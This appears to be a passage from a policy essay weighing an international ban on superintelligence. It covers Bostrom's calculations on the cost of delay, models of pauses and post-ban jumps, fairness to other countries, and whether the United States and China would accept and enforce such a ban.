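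This is a good reply if superintelligence is near and decisive. If it is decades away, or would give its owner only a modest advantage, a ban would create strong new powers to prevent a concentration of power that was not about to happen. Even in the first case, the reply justifies only the powers that a ban needs, which makes monitoring a training run easier to defend than tracking a researcher for life.

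The enforcers could also become a danger, since MIRI's draft would give American and Chinese officials detailed knowledge of everyone else's AI projects. The drafters recognise that leaders might one day weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A ban could reduce the race to two competitors unless inspectors can also constrain the United States and China.

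### What delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure many of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest calculation, people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone at once, building it raises average life expectancy when

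(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

The result depends heavily on how much life success would add. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Governments could also wait for safety research to reduce the danger. Let p be the initial risk, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

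or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With Bostrom's death rates, it gives these waits:

| Initial risk of extinction | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

The percentages at the top are proportional, so a 10% fall reduces a 50% risk to 45% in the first year. Waiting is most useful when the danger is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research barely reduces the danger, people die of other causes while they wait. The decades-long halt that the MIRI drafters think might be necessary makes sense in this model only if the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

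These figures count only people alive today. In a reply to critics on the forum LessWrong, where the paper appeared as *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only them is the correct moral view. Including future generations changes the answer greatly. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a delay of 50 years would take up 0.005% of that time and would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.005 percentage points. The 97% limit also does not settle whether anyone may impose such a gamble on people who refuse it. Häggström, who at 58 has less time to wait than most people, replies in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

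Economists who start from different assumptions can reach almost the opposite conclusion. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their baseline, a planner acting for humanity would develop it only if the probability of doom were below 0.28%. The planner is averse to risk, and extra wealth can improve life only up to a limit, so abundance adds little compared with what extinction would take away. If wellbeing can grow without limit, the planner may accept the risk, but would still pay a great deal to reduce it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* falls between these extremes. It finds that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

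The expert panel's median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Both are well above the limit of 0.28% and far below the limit of 97%, so better forecasts alone would not settle the argument. People also have to decide whether future generations count and how much a successful superintelligence would improve life.

A short delay might do much less harm than an indefinite ban. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe low without falling more than a year behind schedule. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development at the original pace. If safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to work, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of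 the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years. In Gan's main scenario, where research is more productive, the initial safety work takes as little as 7.5 months and the loss is 4.1%. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so someone who considers AI less dangerous would expect a much smaller reduction in risk.

Any ban on superintelligence gives up the benefits that only superintelligence could provide. How much else it gives up depends on its design. MIRI's draft, for example, would spare existing models and some medical AI. Better medicine would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom calculates that if people knew age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Governments that want a long ban therefore have a strong reason to fund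 permitted medical AI generously.

Bostrom would rather move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly, because researchers can learn most from the actual system. The MIRI drafters reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a late pause might come after the disaster. But if nothing alarming happens after an early pause, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to support another when they need it.

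A temporary ban could also become permanent without anyone choosing that. The officials in charge may be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and their successors may feel the same when the planned end date arrives. Having the ban expire unless the United States and China both agreed to extend it would prevent this, but it would also let either country end the ban before researchers had solved the problem it was meant to give them time to solve.

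### A sudden jump when the ban ends

If factories keep making chips during a halt, AI could advance very quickly afterwards. In Gan's main scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it makes research twice as fast. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to progress from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a company paused at the start of this period and then resumed with its usual share of computing power, Gan's equations would give these results:

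| Length of pause | Time for the same progress afterwards | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 1 year | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A two-year pause would thus delay the final result by only about a year and then compress 18 months of change into less than seven months. Society would have little time to learn from one model before the next arrived. Ideas that researchers had developed but not used at scale would make the jump larger.

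A jump need not make the pause harmful overall. In Gan's model, the danger of advancing depends on how far a new AI system goes beyond the last one, regardless of speed, and safety knowledge gained during the pause reduces that danger. Real developers who move fast may skip tests or overlook warnings, so the model probably understates the danger of speed. But a regulator could limit the pace after the ban. A company that resumed a year late could follow its original schedule with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put what it saved into safety research.

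That plan requires an orderly end. If the agreement collapsed, nobody would be able to impose a speed limit, and stored chips would make a collapse more likely even if nobody had broken the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates that the country in second place would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of a pause, but only about 5.7 months after both had complied for two years. In the earlier illustration of inspection delays, halving the time a cheat needed to succeed also halved the chance that a penalty would arrive in time.

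Governments could prevent this by limiting the total number of chips as well as how people use them. MIRI's draft would slow the build-up but not stop it, since supervised factories could keep making chips. The drafters acknowledge that dismantling existing chips and factories could make a breakout take a decade or more, but they preferred to preserve the benefits of current AI. A treaty meant to last for decades would probably have to give up more of those benefits than one meant to last for two years.

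### Fairness to everyone else

Under MIRI's draft, every country except the United States and China would have to accept limits it had little part in setting. Poorer countries would have an especially strong complaint, because the United States and China would decide how long their people had to wait for treatments that only more advanced AI could provide. Bostrom points out that people who are poor, old or ill have the most to gain from an early success with advanced AI and the least time to wait for it. Populations in poor countries are younger, but he finds that they can still expect fewer remaining years on average.

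The race is unfair to them too. A company in California or China that builds superintelligence puts a farmer in Kenya at risk without asking him, and may give him no share of the benefits if it succeeds. The council's unfairness is therefore a reason to reform it, but only a weak reason to prefer no ban. The draft is also fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because its prohibition would bind the leading powers too.

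The drafters expect the council to expand, and suggest offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure. Simply adding members might not help much, since every new veto would slow decisions. As a compromise, a small council could handle urgent inspections while a larger assembly controlled the budget, exemptions for medicine and any extension of the ban. Hobson and Corry would probably remain sceptical, because they think any claim to represent all of humanity reflects the interests of particular states.

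A ban could also favour the leading companies, which could keep selling the best existing models while the law stopped newcomers from training better ones. In a post quoted by RedState, a conservative news site, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel. His complaint was about pacing AI development, but it applies at least as strongly to a ban. Governments could require the leaders to license their models on fair terms, although this would give the enforcement agency another task.

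### The case for a narrow mandate

*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that the more urgently the world needs a central authority, the more tightly it should limit what that authority can do. Its example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments tolerate partly because it deals only with nuclear technology. If campaigners used the agency's inspectors to promote women's rights in Iran, the essay argues, the agency would lose its credibility and Iran might get a nuclear bomb. The essay also suggests that supporters of a new global agency should be willing to abolish an existing central one. That is a poor test, because closing an American pension office would not limit what AI inspectors can do.

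Bostrom's argument also supports only narrow powers. He defends policing that can stop acts a very large majority strongly opposes, and global governance that can solve problems that would otherwise devastate civilisation. Neither requires an agency with authority over trade, speech or employment. However, he notes that a single dominant superpower could in theory provide the necessary control, so a narrow purpose does not guarantee a legitimate or accountable enforcer.

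A narrow mandate for enforcing an AI ban might let inspectors count chips, check training runs and investigate forbidden research, but bar them from sharing their findings with tax authorities or ordinary police. Courts could review searches, and inspectors could publish how often they used each power. Parts of MIRI's draft would fit these limits badly. Its suggested conditions on unemployment and the concentration of power would let governments use a rule meant to prevent extinction to settle much wider disputes. MIRI also expects that the research restrictions may have to cover new approaches to AI. That expansion is easier to defend, because a fixed list of methods would soon be outdated, but a body other than the inspectorate should have to approve it.

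A narrow mandate would reduce the danger of abuse and make the agency easier for governments to accept, but it would not make the most powerful governments obey. The essay concedes that these governments can ignore the atomic agency. An AI agency with the same weakness would have the least control over the countries most able to build superintelligence.

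## Would the United States and China accept and enforce a ban?

The United States and China could together enforce a ban on almost any other country. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The United States and China could also break a ban more easily than any other country, and nobody could force either to comply without unacceptable consequences.

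### Who could coerce a great power?

Both governments can control their own companies. For example, an American order in June 2026 took Anthropic's best models off the market the same evening. A ban would be harder to enforce against a government that wants superintelligence for itself, since only the other great power could put much pressure on it.

In AI, the United States has far more leverage. It has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, though the Korea Times' figures imply a much smaller gap. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that chips rented abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. Hong Kong's index of technology shares fell 13% over two weeks in November as Washington moved to stop these rentals, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise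 caution*.

China can retaliate outside AI. In September 2025 the United States extended its technology export controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and the next month China announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports. By the end of October each side had agreed to suspend its measures for a year, as Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι* reports. China has also made itself less vulnerable to tariffs by relying less on the American market, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*.

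Michael McFaul writes in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a complete break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. That is about a third of 1% of American output each year. McFaul also expects lasting damage to the country's competitiveness. A president who believed AI could cause human extinction would consider this a small price for avoiding it.

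### Would a rival believe the threat?

American chip policy gives rivals some reason to doubt American threats. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) pointed out that earlier administrations had justified the restrictions on grounds of national security, not money. The risk analysts at RANE (2025) predicted that such concessions would embolden China to ask for more and to combine threats with offers. The October truce and the December decision to allow sales of the H200 fit this prediction, though they do not show what Chinese leaders concluded. China made concessions on rare earths in the same truce, so Americans have similar grounds to doubt Chinese threats.

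Disagreement within Washington adds to the uncertainty. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes how the H200 decision set Congress against the White House. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would give both chambers 30 days to review and possibly block each export licence for advanced chips.

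This kind of doubt raises the penalty that a treaty needs. In the earlier example, where inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, the required penalty would rise from about 1.1 to about 46 if the cheat thought there was only a one-in-five chance that anyone would act on the discovery.

Past retreats may matter less than this suggests. The political scientist Daryl Press studied crises of the 1930s and the Cold War and concluded that leaders judged a threat mainly by whether their opponent had the power and interest to carry it out in that crisis. The United States has also held firm at least once. It tightened its chip rules on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the restrictions after the meeting (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

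If Press is right, a threat to enforce a ban is believable when backing down would be worse for the enforcer than carrying it out. A government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would meet this condition. The threat's credibility therefore depends heavily on whether leaders fear superintelligence and whether their rivals know it.

### What shared fear has achieved between enemies

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had no safe way to punish each other, yet they limited their nuclear weapons. Lee argues in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* that cooperation became possible once it was clear that the weapons could destroy both sides. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led within a year to a hotline between the two capitals and a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The first limits on long-range missiles followed in 1972.

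The United States and the Soviet Union could enforce these limits without threatening war, because each could watch the other's missile sites by satellite and build more weapons if the other cheated. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defence. The United States made removing it a condition for new agreements on strategic weapons, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it.

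The United States could argue about one illegal radar for six years without serious harm because the radar did not determine the outcome of the Cold War. Enforcement this slow would work for AI only while both countries were far from superintelligence.

Critics draw other lessons from the Cold War. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that American power and alliances did more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But this argument is about how a great power restrains other countries, and if anything it supports having strong enforcers. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) attributes technology races to opposed aims for the world order, which an AI agreement would not change. However, American and Soviet aims were at least as opposed, and the two countries still reached agreements.

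Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that an American visitor to Beijing told a Chinese counterpart how the superpowers had moved towards nuclear coordination after the Cuban crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Arms control did not cause the Soviet collapse, but Chinese leaders who associate the two will be wary of the precedent.

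Lee sees more hope in the Chinese government's concern for its own stability. AI that hacked state institutions or spread disorder would threaten the government's control, and China has recently published a third version of its AI safety framework. This concern gives the government a reason to restrain Chinese developers even without a treaty, but not by itself a reason to accept American inspectors.

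### Where the two governments stand

Neither government has accepted a ban. After meeting Xi in Washington in September 2026, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He sounded milder after the November meeting in Shenzhen, when he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", which is now the administration's name for all AI.

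Chinese officials speak more warmly of international rules. In September a foreign ministry spokesman warned that "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (Lagardien, *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI*, 2026). In Shenzhen Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026).

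China has also tried to build institutions. In July 2025 it became the first major power to formally propose an international AI body, according to Völkerrechtsblog. In 2026 it announced a World AI Cooperation Organisation of 38 countries. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* describes the organisation's purpose as helping developing countries adopt AI, which is nearly the opposite of a ban. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, acknowledge that Chinese diplomacy on AI may have been more show than substance. None of these positions would stop China from building superintelligence.

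The September summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks each government first needs to make its own companies report incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

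In November Bessent announced that the dialogue was in place and said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, he said Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work.

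The understanding extends one from November 2024, which ruled out letting AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Such promises need little enforcement because neither country wants a machine to start a war. A promise to give up superintelligence would need more, because at least one of the two governments wants to win the race to build it. Bessent distinguished the military agreement from that race, in which he said "we must stay ahead".

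### Pressure from legislators and other governments

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, its October 2025 appeal for a prohibition, drew support from political opponents and from both countries. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists. The statement is only a few dozen words long and leaves open who would enforce the prohibition.

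In Britain, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September 2026 to support ControlAI's bill. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to build a coalition for an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). Parliament scheduled the second reading, a bill's first full debate, for 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says the bill is unlikely to get much further without government backing.

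The American bill's prospects changed somewhat when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions were still in committee after the election. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but Trump could veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The bill's temporary pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes, which is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

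Amodei's November essay, which announced Anthropic's training delay, also outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier developers and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Earlier in the year, Amodei had asked for a power to block releases, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. A power to block training would also address risks that arise before release, when a model can already escape or speed up research. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and an American law would not constrain China unless it chose to adopt the same rules.

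At the United Nations in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders have since endorsed an international AI agency. These leaders can give a treaty legitimacy, but few of their countries have frontier developers to restrain.

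### Trading AI only with countries that meet the standard

Robert Trager (2026), who directs research on AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In *Foreign Affairs*, he proposes an international standards body that governments could set up within months. It would certify countries whose laws met its AI safety standards and publicly name those whose laws did not. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries.

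His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators stop money laundering, but doesn't send inspectors into banks. It puts countries that fail on a grey list or a blacklist. Members must apply extra checks to transactions with blacklisted countries. Banks that get these checks wrong risk enormous fines, so many stop doing business in those countries. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

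A country outside Trager's system would comply to keep trading with its members. The Netherlands could refuse to supply it with chipmaking machines, South Korea with memory and Japan with materials. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which sets out an earlier design, would also have members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. For most governments, losing both the supplies and the customers would be worse than adopting the standards.

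Trager thinks Washington and Beijing would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. The FATF's record with great powers is less encouraging. In 2016 it found that the United States failed its standard on identifying the real owners of companies, but did not put the country on its grey list. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership, but members could not agree to Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia. South Korea and Japan, which rely on American military protection, would also be reluctant to cut off the United States.

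Other countries could more easily put pressure on American companies. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose argument PYMNTS summarises, want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to join the European Union in admitting AI products only after testing and independent audits. A company that needed customers in those countries would have to comply even if Washington stayed out, but this pressure would not work on a secret military project, which has no customers.

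Trager's standards would also be weaker than a ban. They could forbid the release of models that pose severe biological risks, but would allow AI to design its successors under strict oversight if people could halt the process. And because the body would mostly read laws and collect data from companies, it could fail to notice if a government passed a strong law but exempted its own laboratories.

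### Using law that binds states without their signature

*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that company leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh, formerly the State Department's chief lawyer, has made progress without a treaty before. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when official efforts to settle the law of cyberspace had stalled, he and other specialists began publishing statements on how existing law protected hospitals, elections and infrastructure from cyber operations. More than 100 experts signed each statement. The group also plans to address AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*.

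Existing law is useful because some of it binds even countries that refuse to join treaties. Under customary international law, which comes from the general practice of states, a government must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that a customary duty to prevent serious harm to the climate applies even to countries outside the climate treaties. Lawyers could argue that a government has a similar duty not to let its AI developers endanger everyone else. They would have to persuade courts that a state breaches this duty by taking the risk, because a judgment after a disaster would come too late.

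A state that ignored such a ruling could face countermeasures. These are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending a trade agreement, that an injured state may take against the wrongdoer if they are proportionate and involve no force. A legal finding would thus make sanctions easier to justify and coordinate, but it would have less effect on the strongest countries. The United States rejected a 1986 judgment against its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and China rejected a 2016 ruling on its claims in the South China Sea. Neither faced penalties severe enough to change its position.

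### Transparency first, penalties later

The Korea Times recommends a slower route that starts with voluntary pledges and independent evaluation and leads to binding rules and an international enforcement body. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, would begin with restraints that each side already has reason to observe, such as rules for what to do when an automated military system raises an alarm. These need little trust, and each time both sides keep to them, they build a record that could support a more demanding agreement. The incident channel agreed in September would be a natural start.

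The ozone treaties developed in this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required its members to do little more than cooperate on research and share information. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added limits and trade restrictions. Climate policy began with a similar framework in 1992, but governments have never agreed on strong penalties. The ozone negotiators had growing evidence of damage and the prospect of substitutes for the harmful chemicals. Transparency about AI might supply similar evidence, but it would not make superintelligence less attractive to a government that expected to control it.

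At first, a non-member would lose only warnings of incidents and access to shared testing methods. Those benefits might persuade a worried government to join, but losing them would not restrain an ambitious one. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle Chinese AI unless China agrees to mutual restraint. The threat would be more persuasive if the deal also offered China a way to stop being second, such as a joint project or equal limits on compute.

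Slowing American AI development could also slow China's, even without China's agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each model back for six months, Chinese developers would have six months' less progress to copy, so the gap might hardly change. This works for delays but not for a permanent ban, because Chinese developers would eventually overtake American ones that had stopped.

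An early agreement could make later penalties harder to block. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could trigger the return of UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to stop it, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and Russia and China could not prevent it, although they refused to recognise the restored sanctions. An AI agreement could similarly impose export bans after a confirmed violation unless both the United States and China voted to suspend them. Neither could then veto penalties against itself, but both would have to accept the rule while each still expected the other to be the one that cheated.
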